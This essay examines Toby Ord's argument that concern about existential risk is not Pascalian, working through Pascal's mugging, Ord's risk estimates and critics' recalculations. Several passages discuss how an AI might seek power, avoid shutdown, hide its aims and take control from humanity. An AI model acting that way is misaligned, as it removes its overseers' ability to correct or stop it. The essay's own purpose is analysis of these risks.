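# Toby Ord's reply that concern about existential risk is not Pascalian fanaticism

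## The charge of Pascalian reasoning and Ord's answer to it

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University whose early work concerned global poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible. He turned to the long-term future late and, he writes, reluctantly. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) argues that humanity now has the power to destroy itself but lacks the wisdom to handle that power, and that safeguarding its future is the defining challenge of our time. He puts the chance of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. The largest risk he identifies is unaligned artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence and pursues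 goals that conflict with human flourishing. He puts that risk at about 1 in 10.

Critics often object that the case for reducing existential risk multiplies a tiny probability of preventing disaster by the value of everything the human future could hold, so that the product outweighs any other use of the same money or effort. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, the same kind of calculation leads a man to hand his wallet to an obvious fraud. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century suggests the reply that the probability involved is not tiny.

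An *existential catastrophe* is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia with no way out. A permanent loss of control over the future, for instance to AI systems, also qualifies, so the 1 in 6 estimate covers more than the probability that everyone dies. *Existential risk* is the probability of an existential catastrophe within a stated period, here usually the next hundred years. The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for certain. Few people find that shocking, but the reasoning becomes troubling when the probability is tiny and the value of the outcome is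 large enough to make up for it.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, coined the name in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), which imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for repeated exponentiation. With two arrows, the number is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, it is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and with four it is far larger still.

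Yudkowsky was bothered by how short the expression is. One standard way to assign probabilities gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and a few symbols are enough to write a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. The stranger can therefore raise the number of victims much faster than the threat loses plausibility, and a machine that reasoned strictly in this way would pay. Yudkowsky offered no solution, saying only that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

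In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the puzzle into a dialogue with explicit numbers. Nick Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as Ord did. The victim in his dialogue is Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, in return for 100 livres tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep such a promise. The mugger raises his offer to 20,000 livres, but Pascal still declines, reasonably, because he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

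The mugger needs an offer that does not lose credibility as it grows, and he gets one by claiming magic powers. He can grant any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal has already agreed that he maximises expected utility, that his utility has no upper bound, and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. He thinks it a quadrillion to one against that the powers are real. That the man has them and would also honour any promise, however extravagant, gets a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Only now does the mugger name his price. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would break even, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

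(1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion days = 100 days

Pascal would get 100 expected days in exchange for one. He admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so the usual objections to infinity in Pascal's original wager do not apply.

*Fanaticism* is the principle that for any sure good, a large enough good is better even at an arbitrarily small probability. The mugging story makes this principle look absurd, but anyone who maximises expected value and sets no ceiling on value accepts it. Fanaticism is a general claim about gambles, whereas the mugging is one case, and it works only if the victim's credence falls more slowly than the promises rise. A fanatic whose credence fell as fast as the promises rose would keep his wallet, as Pascal did while the mugger was promising only livres. Refusing to pay is also not enough to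 escape fanaticism. The reviewer of Ord's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that doing so requires giving up at least one of several innocent-looking views about how to compare gambles. A choice is called *Pascalian* when it rests on a minute probability of an enormous stake.

### Why critics bring the charge

Arguments for reducing existential risk do often involve enormous stakes. Ord notes that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, compared with the two hundred thousand humanity has existed, and he dedicates the book in part to "the trillions to come". If a future that large counts at full value, it can outweigh nearly anything, and some authors have said so outright.

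Bostrom is the usual example. A New Yorker profile, which a commenter quotes under Wiblin (2015), *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, reports his calculation. If there is even a 1% chance of a future in which vast numbers of digital minds thrive across the cosmos, then reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion present-day lives. This requires the good future to hold at least 10<sup>42</sup> lives, far more than the "trillions" in the journalist's paraphrase. The reduction in risk is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, ten thousand times smaller than the probability Pascal gave to the mugger. Critics are right to call this argument Pascalian.

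The parallel is close enough that Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* rewrites the dialogue around it. The mugger now draws on research about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, and the victim is Pascal's descendant, who also maximises expected utility. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a simpler example. Suppose that preserving humanity's potential is billions of times better than saving 100 people alive today. Maximising expected value would then require giving up the certainty of saving the 100 for a one-in-a-billion chance of preserving that potential, a conclusion many readers will be reluctant to accept.

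### Ord's answer

Ord has known about the mugging since at least 2009, when Bostrom thanked him for comments on the dialogue. Even so, a reader has to reconstruct his answer from the figures in the book and from remarks he made while discussing other questions. These figures and remarks suggest a consistent answer.

Three years before the book came out, Ord gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that if there is "a substantial chance" of losing humanity's future within a few centuries, a lot of people would accept that this is among the most pressing issues. To show how odd the opposite view is, he imagined Angela Merkel being unconcerned about a 50% chance that humanity would end during her time in office. He also called some of the early thinking about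 astronomical stakes "a bit rash" because saving a single life also affects later generations, so it is unfair to count the whole future on one side of the comparison and only the short term on the other. This is a different fault from the one the critics allege.

By 2020 he had numbers. In the interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he gives the figures of 1 in 6 overall and 10% for AI. In an article for Oxford's alumni, the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, he describes the 1 in 6 as "a very appreciable chance that this is the end". And in the book he adds that a sceptic who put the risk from AI at 1 in 100 would still be looking at a key global priority. (The word "fanatical" does come up when he returns to 80,000 Hours in 2023, but there it means going all-in on one goal at the expense of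 everything else, which is another subject.)

Set out in steps, the answer runs:

1. A case for action is Pascalian only if it rests on a minute probability of an enormous stake.
2. The probability of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 1 in 6, and the probability of one from unaligned AI is about 1 in 10.
3. Probabilities of that size are not minute.
4. Human action can lower these risks, and by more than a minute amount.
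5. So the case for reducing existential risk is not Pascalian, and one can accept it without accepting fanaticism.

Ord states only a weaker version of premise 4, but the argument needs the full premise. He writes that human action causes the greatest risks and can address them, which leaves open how much any given action achieves.

Ord's reply also covers only his main case, not every argument in the book. In a note he suggests that even people who see no good in creating happy lives have a reason to prevent extinction, since our descendants might one day relieve the suffering of alien species. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this relies on the mere chance that such aliens exist and that we could help them, which makes it Pascalian again. The objection seems right, but Ord can drop the suggestion with little loss to his case.

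### Others who give the same answer

Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging, has insisted on premise 1 for years. He states it in the heading of one of his comments, *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*. If a large payoff were enough to make a choice Pascalian, then taking precautions against a likely nuclear war would be Pascalian.

Yudkowsky is just as firm that his own concern about AI does not rest on such reasoning. "I don't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts," he writes in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013). He thinks that if a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, some other project should offer a better chance of an equally large effect, and one should work on that instead. He gives the example of a conversation between physicists before the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi had dismissed a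 nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote when it means we may die of it, and that he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

Rabi's remark is one of the best defences of premise 3. But Yudkowsky takes the story as a warning that people can invent probabilities to suit their argument. He suspects that Fermi made up the ten per cent figure, and would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had seen Rabi's reply coming. People who worry about a risk can likewise invent high probabilities to support their case.

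The blogger Ozy Brennan makes the case for a general audience in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. Brennan asked people who work on AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade. They said 10%, 20%, 50%, and sometimes 99%. None said the chance was one in a sextillion but worth working on because septillions of future people were at stake. Brennan thinks their estimates are too high, partly because people who reach gloomy conclusions about AI tend to take jobs in AI safety. If pressed, Brennan would say perhaps 1%. But even 1% is too large to be Pascalian, since roughly that share of Americans is in prison or jail at any one time.

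Writers disagree about how small a probability must be to count as minute. Brennan thinks that people with some practice can reason tolerably well about chances of 1 in 10,000 but not about chances near 1 in a billion. Yudkowsky says that anyone who plans a life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed. Premise 3 doesn't need an exact threshold, because 1 in 6 and 1 in 10 are both far above 1 in 10,000.

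The numbers for premise 4 come from Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours. In the 2015 post, Wiblin describes what someone in AI safety might believe. This person puts the chance that humanity creates a superintelligence within a hundred years at 10%, and the chance that harder and earlier work can solve the safety problem at 30%. They also think a team of five who spend their careers on the problem would raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying 10% by 0.3% gives the team a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member a share of 0.006%. Wiblin compares this to voting, or to being one more researcher on a cure for malaria, and notes that the calculation includes no gigantic payoff. He is happy for critics to call the inputs far too optimistic, as long as they argue about the inputs.

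His answer and Yudkowsky's are not quite consistent. A share of 0.006% is about 1 in 17,000, which is worse odds than the 1 in 10,000 that Yudkowsky thinks will ruin a life plan. Yudkowsky addresses this in a note at the end of his post, where he says that the whole route to a good outcome has to be likely enough. Once a large project has a serious chance of success, he argues, each extra dollar or hour will raise that chance only slightly, and this is not Pascalian. Wiblin defends the individual's choice by pointing to other long shots that sensible people take, so a reader could accept either defence and reject the other.

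### What the answer depends on

Whether Ord's answer succeeds depends on three quantities. The first is the *baseline risk*, the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody takes the action in question. Ord's estimates of 1 in 6 and 1 in 10 are close to baseline risks, although they include some guesses about how humanity will respond. His reply probably still works if these estimates are ten times too high, but it fails if they are a million times too high.

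The *probability of making a difference* is the amount by which an action lowers the probability of catastrophe. It cannot exceed the baseline risk, but it can be much smaller. The one-in-a-billion chance in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of one per cent are both probabilities of this kind. One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, makes the same point in a comment under *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, saying that the risk may be substantial while a typical person can change it only by a vanishingly small amount.

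The *value at stake* is how much better things go if the catastrophe does not happen. Multiplied by the probability of making a difference, it gives the expected value of the action. Whether the value at stake is astronomical depends partly on what happens after this century. A high estimate of the risk therefore only partly helps Ord's case, because, as he told Wiblin and colleagues, humanity cannot survive many centuries at a risk like the present one. He expects that within a few centuries we will either bring the risk down or fail. The hypothesis that risk is high now and will be far lower for those who get through is called the *time of perils*, a phrase Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Most of the value in a very long future depends on this hypothesis being true.

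## How Ord reaches 1 in 6, and whether the figures are too high

Ord gets to 1 in 6 by going through the risks one at a time and giving his own best estimate for each over the next hundred years. Aird (2020), in a database of published estimates of existential risk, lists most of these figures, and Ord went over them with Wiblin and colleagues:

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
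|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
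| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All of them together | 1 in 6 |

The rows add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, which is close enough to 1 in 6 for figures this rough. AI makes up more than half of the sum, and the top four rows make up nearly all of it.

Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise. He means them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, who also wrote *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, thought a factor of three was remarkably confident for a subject like this, and suspected that even the orders of magnitude are uncertain.

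Ord's estimates of the natural risks are the best supported. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries, and at a risk of 1% per century the chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be well below 1%. Ord can't use the same argument for new technologies, because only a couple of centuries have passed since the industrial revolution. He calculates that such a short record can't rule out a risk as high as 50% per century.

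Ord's 1 in 6 already takes into account the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the risk at 1 in 3. He halves that because he expects near misses and obvious signs of danger to make people take the risks more seriously. One donor or researcher can assume that everyone else's efforts will go ahead anyway, so their baseline is 1 in 6. When humanity as a whole is deciding whether to take the problem seriously, the baseline is closer to 1 in 3.

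### The 1 in 10 for AI

In the 2020 interview Ord broke the AI figure into two parts. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that somebody builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and that if this happens there is about a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 50% comes from his own knowledge of the field and from surveys in which AI experts and members of the public gave roughly the same answer. The 20% is much more a matter of judgement. Humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their cognitive abilities. Ord sees no reason to assume that we would keep control after building something with greater abilities. He adds that the people trying to align such systems with human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He also worries that if developers disagree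 about the danger, the ones who think it is small will be the ones who go ahead.

Ord's 10% estimate for AI covers any permanent loss of control, not only extinction. "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk," he told Wiblin and colleagues. He reasoned that an AI that went badly wrong might keep humans around because it found them interesting. Headlines tend to omit this distinction, as in Steven Stern's article *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). Stern counts rogue AI among the less worrying threats, which amounts to rejecting more than half of Ord's total.

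Aird also wondered what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord mostly describes an AI that seizes power, but he also mentions a gradual shift to an AI-controlled world and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If he left those out of the 1 in 10, his figure for the total risk from AI should be higher.

Even if superhuman AI were certain to arrive, Ord's 10% estimate would only double, but his 20% estimate for the chance of losing control could be too high by a factor of ten or a thousand.

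### Fodor's recalculation

Aird's database includes a reply to Ord from 2020 by James Fodor, who accepts something like the 50% and disputes the rest. For Fodor, an AI catastrophe has three further requirements. The AI must be able to take over, it must have a reason to, and it must then either kill everyone or keep control for good. He thinks each of these unlikely and counts "unlikely" as 10%:

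0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

That is 1 in 2,000, or two hundred times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor points out that Hitler and Stalin rose by taking over existing institutions with the help of loyal followers, rather than through intellect alone. An AI without a body might find it hard to do the same. He also doubts that an AI would have to maximise anything, since people often settle for what is good enough. And an AI that did take over might later change its aims, so a bad situation need not be permanent.

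Fodor's answer depends too heavily on what "unlikely" means. If each of his three steps had a 30% chance instead of 10%, the total would be 27 times as high, at 1.35%. Three steps of about 58% each would give Ord's 20%. Fodor's estimate for the last step looks especially low, because an AI with the power and the motive to take over from humanity could presumably keep control. Aird notes that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with much higher estimates. Shah put the last step at 99%, and got about 8% for a case in which many AI systems take over together. Fodor himself warns readers not to take his numbers very seriously.

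Fodor argued in 2020 that deep learning was tied to particular tasks and did not generalise well. That argument is much weaker now that a single language model writes software, proves theorems and discusses nearly any subject. But his 1 in 2,000 estimate doesn't depend on it, since he gave superhuman AI a 50% chance anyway.

### Whether AI would seek power

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would be a lot less concerned about AI if not for the analogy with humanity's own rise to power and older arguments that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to deceive people and seize control.

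In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds the arguments about seizing control inadequate. He accepts that power is useful for most goals, but he thinks it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He doesn't think slight misalignment is enough to cause a catastrophe either. An AI that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned, but it would not destroy humanity's future.

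He also addresses a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with some reward, and show that if the rewards are shuffled among the states, the agent does best under most shufflings by keeping more options open. Being switched off is a single state with no way out, so under most shufflings the agent does better by staying on.

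Thorstad replies by imagining that the "off" state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most shufflings favour going there. If agents would behave that way, dangerous ones could easily be made harmless. If that prediction is silly, because a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, then counting options was never a good guide to what an agent would do about being switched off. Training also doesn't produce values at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street above robbing her, and he didn't come to that preference by chance.

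This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the theorem settles the matter, but it is weaker against Ord. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek catastrophic amounts of power. Ord only needs a 1 in 5 chance that humanity loses control, and one ruthless system among many scrupulous ones might be enough to cause that. Thorstad gives no probability of his own. Still, Ord named these arguments as a reason for his concern, so if they are as weak as Thorstad thinks, Ord should lower his 1 in 5 estimate somewhat.

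Thorstad draws some of his evidence from GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of an AI that follows instructions absurdly literally. But Ord had already allowed for this by 2024, when he said that the challenge with language models was no longer to give them enough information about ethics but to make them care. A good answer to a hypothetical question is evidence that a model understands ethics, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with real power. Thorstad himself notes that a system that aimed to disempower humanity would have reason to hide it.

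In 2024 Ord gave no new figures, because the old ones were rounded and none had changed much. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He welcomed governments' new interest in AI and worried about the race between the largest technology companies.

AI has advanced so quickly since 2020 that a 50% chance of superhuman AI within a century now looks low. Raising it to 90% would bring Ord's estimate of the risk from AI to 18%, if the chance of losing control stayed at 20%. That chance might also change, because faster progress raises it by leaving less time to solve alignment, while models that can accurately interpret what people want may lower it.

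### The 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics

Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is easier to attack. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, looks through Ord's writing on biology for an argument for this figure and doesn't find one. Ord describes pathogens escaping from laboratories, but nobody thinks that another pandemic like the 1918 flu would have a 1 in 30 chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A thousand-page report for the US government on research that makes pathogens more dangerous modelled nothing worse than 80 million deaths.

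Ord also describes the Soviet bioweapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and stockpiles of smallpox and plague. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little the programme achieved. A leading expert concluded that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even a battle. Ord's other example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and, he writes, wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad disputes this account of the cult's aims, and adds that Ord needs to show that such groups will have the means to destroy humanity.

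Not all of this criticism succeeds. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he doesn't think much of the risk comes from laboratory research. He worries more about germs designed to kill. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders their spread, whereas a weapons programme or a cult could aim directly at killing. One of Thorstad's readers also objected, fairly, that nobody can have empirical evidence today about what amateur biologists will be able to do in 2085. Ord never claimed that his few pages on each risk would force a reader to accept his number.

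But that leaves the 1 in 30 resting on Ord's judgement, and other people's judgements are very different. Aird's database includes Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate that the existential risk from biowarfare and bioterrorism is 0.00019% a year, or about 1 in 5,000 over a century. Thorstad thinks even this has little support. Fodor's figure is 1 in 500,000, although he counts only extinction and multiplies five small numbers to get it, which raises the same problem as before. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate much higher than either, 2% for extinction by 2100 from the single biggest engineered pandemic.

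Even if Fodor is right about both AI and pandemics, the rest of Ord's table still adds up to nearly 6%, almost all of it from unforeseen risks and the "other" risks from human activity. However, these are the least supported estimates in the table. His main argument for the unforeseen risks is that people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict what we now consider the greatest dangers.

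### What other forecasters think

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, discuss the most elaborate attempt to forecast these risks in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, spent months trying to change each other's minds. Few succeeded. The medians appear below beside older figures from Aird's database:

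| Who, and when | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% |
| AI experts in a survey, 2017 | An extremely bad long-run outcome from AI, such as extinction | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 0.05% |
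| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

Ord is at the high end, but most of the others were estimating something narrower. His 10% includes futures in which humans survive without control, which the tournament's 3% excludes. All of these forecasts also predate most of the recent progress in AI, so they are better evidence of what people thought then than of what they would think now. The forecasters also disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the AI experts in the tournament gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

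### The objection from weak evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these numbers deserves much weight. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones, but there is no comparable record for AI. The blogger titotal argues similarly in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

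A forecaster's track record doesn't help either, because someone who exaggerates every remote risk could still have an excellent one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

If they are right, Ord may be wrong to rest his defence on the size of the probability. An astronomer might show from good data that a tracking programme has a one in a trillion chance of averting an impact, and that would not feel much like a mugging. The mugger's offer may be so suspicious because its probability has no evidence behind it and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. On this view, a made-up probability of 10% could be Pascalian too.

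Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has defended a mathematical version of this suspicion. Suppose you expect most actions to do about zero good, give or take one unit, and somebody estimates that a particular action will do X units of good. If the likely error in the estimate is as large as the estimate itself, and both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best guess after combining them is

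X ÷ (1 + X²)

An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the mugger would do worse by promising more.

This doesn't refute Ord's 10% so easily. He describes it as an average over a broad range of possible risks, so it already takes some account of his uncertainty. Suppose you think there is only a 1 in 10 chance that Ord is roughly right, and that otherwise the risk is one in a million. Your overall estimate should still be about 1%. To get it down to one in ten million, you would have to be at least 99.9999% sure that he is wrong, and weak evidence is a poor basis for that much confidence. The same averaging doesn't help the mugger, because nobody gives his story a 1 in 10 chance.

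Sceptics often start from a tiny probability and ask Ord to convince them it should be higher. He thinks this confuses the way to form beliefs with a useful scientific custom for guarding against false positives. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he says. If typical AI researchers think there is a 50% chance of building something that outthinks us, he would start with a chance of losing control between 5% and 95%.

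Ord is right that a starting point near zero isn't neutral, but his own isn't neutral either. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, objected that if uncertainty were enough to justify concern, we would have to worry about countless things. Ord agreed, and relied instead on the analogy with human intelligence and the arguments about seizing control. So how much his starting point can support depends a good deal on whether Thorstad is right about those arguments.

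There is also a statistical reason to suspect that the largest estimate in a list like Ord's is too high. If ten risks were all really 0.1%, and someone's estimate of each were at random either ten times too high or ten times too low, the largest estimate would almost certainly be 1%. A careful forecaster can correct for this, but readers can't check whether Ord has corrected enough. This concern applies especially to AI, which is both his largest risk and one of his most uncertain.

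Ord also replies that the exact number matters less than people think. He would not consider a 2% risk from AI very different from his own 10%, and he thinks it would call for much the same action. That seems right about whether to act at all, but it is less clear how to divide the effort, since at 2% AI would fall below engineered pandemics in Ord's own table. A 2% risk is also an easy case for his argument, because it is only five times lower than his figure. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 26 times lower, although it covers only extinction, and Fodor's 0.05% is 200 times lower.

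Even Fodor's figure of 1 in 2,000 is far higher than the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose a government restricting the open release of AI models based on such an estimate, because they think the government owes the public an explanation that no forecaster can supply. They don't object to private individuals using these forecasts, but an individual who accepts Fodor's figure would see much less risk to reduce than Ord does.

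## The probability that an action makes a difference

A critic can accept all of Ord's figures and still call concern about existential risk Pascalian. On this objection, a gamble is Pascalian because the action is so unlikely to make a difference, even if the baseline risk is high.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI alignment, illustrates the point with a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). In the story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at 1 in a bajillion, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability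 of hell is 50%.

Nobody should hand over a wallet because of that answer. The 50% is the baseline risk, and the stranger has given no reason to think that paying him would lower it. Ord's 1 in 6 is also a baseline risk, so the case for acting on it needs some reason to think that action would lower it.

Thornley thinks work on AI safety passes this test. He considers the outcome still very open, and he notes that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is much weaker than his objection. Most people on Earth are probably about that close to some head of government, and few of them have much influence on policy. He also gives no number, beyond saying the chance is far better than 1 in a bajillion.

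### Whose probability counts

The relevant probabilities can differ widely, as some invented figures show. Suppose the baseline risk is 10% and a research programme would reduce it by a hundredth, to 9.9%. The programme then has a 1 in 1,000 probability of making a difference. If 10,000 people share the work, their average share of that probability is 1 in 10 million.

The relevant probability depends on who is choosing. A government deciding whether to fund the whole programme should use the 1 in 1,000 figure. For a graduate deciding whether to join, the figure is nearer 1 in 10 million, but this is an average and may mislead her, since the tenth person to join probably adds more than the ten-thousandth.

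Ord's reply is strongest when it is applied to what governments and societies should do, which is the subject of much of the public argument about existential risk. Governments can fund research, regulate companies and negotiate treaties, and Ord expects such efforts to halve the total risk. Thornley agrees that if the risk is high, it is safe to assume that the world, or the US government, has a good chance of averting it. He objects only when people use the same argument to reassure an individual.

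In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen tries to extend the reply to individuals. She asks whether people who ignore very small probabilities should still give priority to the long-term future. One argument that they shouldn't is that no single person is likely to make a difference. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, she compares the individual's choice to asteroid defence, where it seems right to take other people's decisions into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of success. She thinks the group does in the case of AI, since $1 billion spent on AI safety would plausibly lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

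Applied to the invented programme, her argument is that if all 10,000 people stay away because a 1 in 10 million chance is too small to bother with, the world loses a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. But one recruit doesn't choose for the other 9,999. If they will do the work anyway, the recruit's decision still settles only one small share of that chance. The argument does give the recruit a reason to distrust any rule of ignoring chances that small, because everyone who followed it would be worse off.

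### Lewis's one in a million

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) that probabilities of 1 in a million or higher are not Pascalian, because people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of that size.

Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still fit a second engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. A pilot who skipped the training would probably never have an accident as a result, but people admire pilots who take it seriously. Lewis also discusses planetary defence. The chance of a planet-killing impact is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers watch for one.

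In Ord's voting example, the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly between 1 and 10 divided by the number of voters, so it falls below 1 in a million in an election with more than 10 million voters. If voting in such an election can be a reasonable way to help other people, then some chances below Ord's threshold are worth taking. The asteroid case has the same implication, because the whole baseline risk is already at or below the threshold and any one astronomer can remove only part of it.

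Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (2018). He finds it hard to think of a view that would undermine the case for mainstream work on the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

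Whether a chance falls below a threshold depends on how one divides the effort, a problem Lewis raises himself. He estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did it once a day for 80 years would have about a 1 in 5 chance of injury. If the threshold were slightly higher, each look would count as a response to a Pascalian risk, although the habit is obviously sensible. He therefore revises his proposal so that a chance does not count as Pascalian if it is at least 1 in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing the effort.

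On that version the invented programme passes, and so does each person who works on it, because the programme as a whole has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A critic can ask what makes a division reasonable. One plausible answer is that the contributions have to add up. Looking both ways a thousand times prevents about a thousand times as much injury as looking once, and more researchers can, up to a point, solve more of a problem, but paying a mugger a thousand times does not make it more likely that he has magic powers. If this is right, the size of an individual's contribution matters less than whether it is part of a substantial total.

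A reader of Lewis objects that Lewis picked cases with good statistics. An estimate of what a year of work on AI safety achieves might multiply five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, so the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. If the estimate were 1 in 1,000, the true chance could be 1 in 100 million.

### Actions that raise the risk

An action can also make things worse. Another of Lewis's readers imagines a country where a woman called Cassie has made a hundred very specific predictions, all correct. She now predicts that the country will probably explode unless every adult stamps the correct foot at the same moment. If they all stamp the left foot, they will either save the country or destroy it at once, and nobody knows which. The baseline risk is high and the inhabitants can greatly affect the outcome, but they have no reason to stamp.

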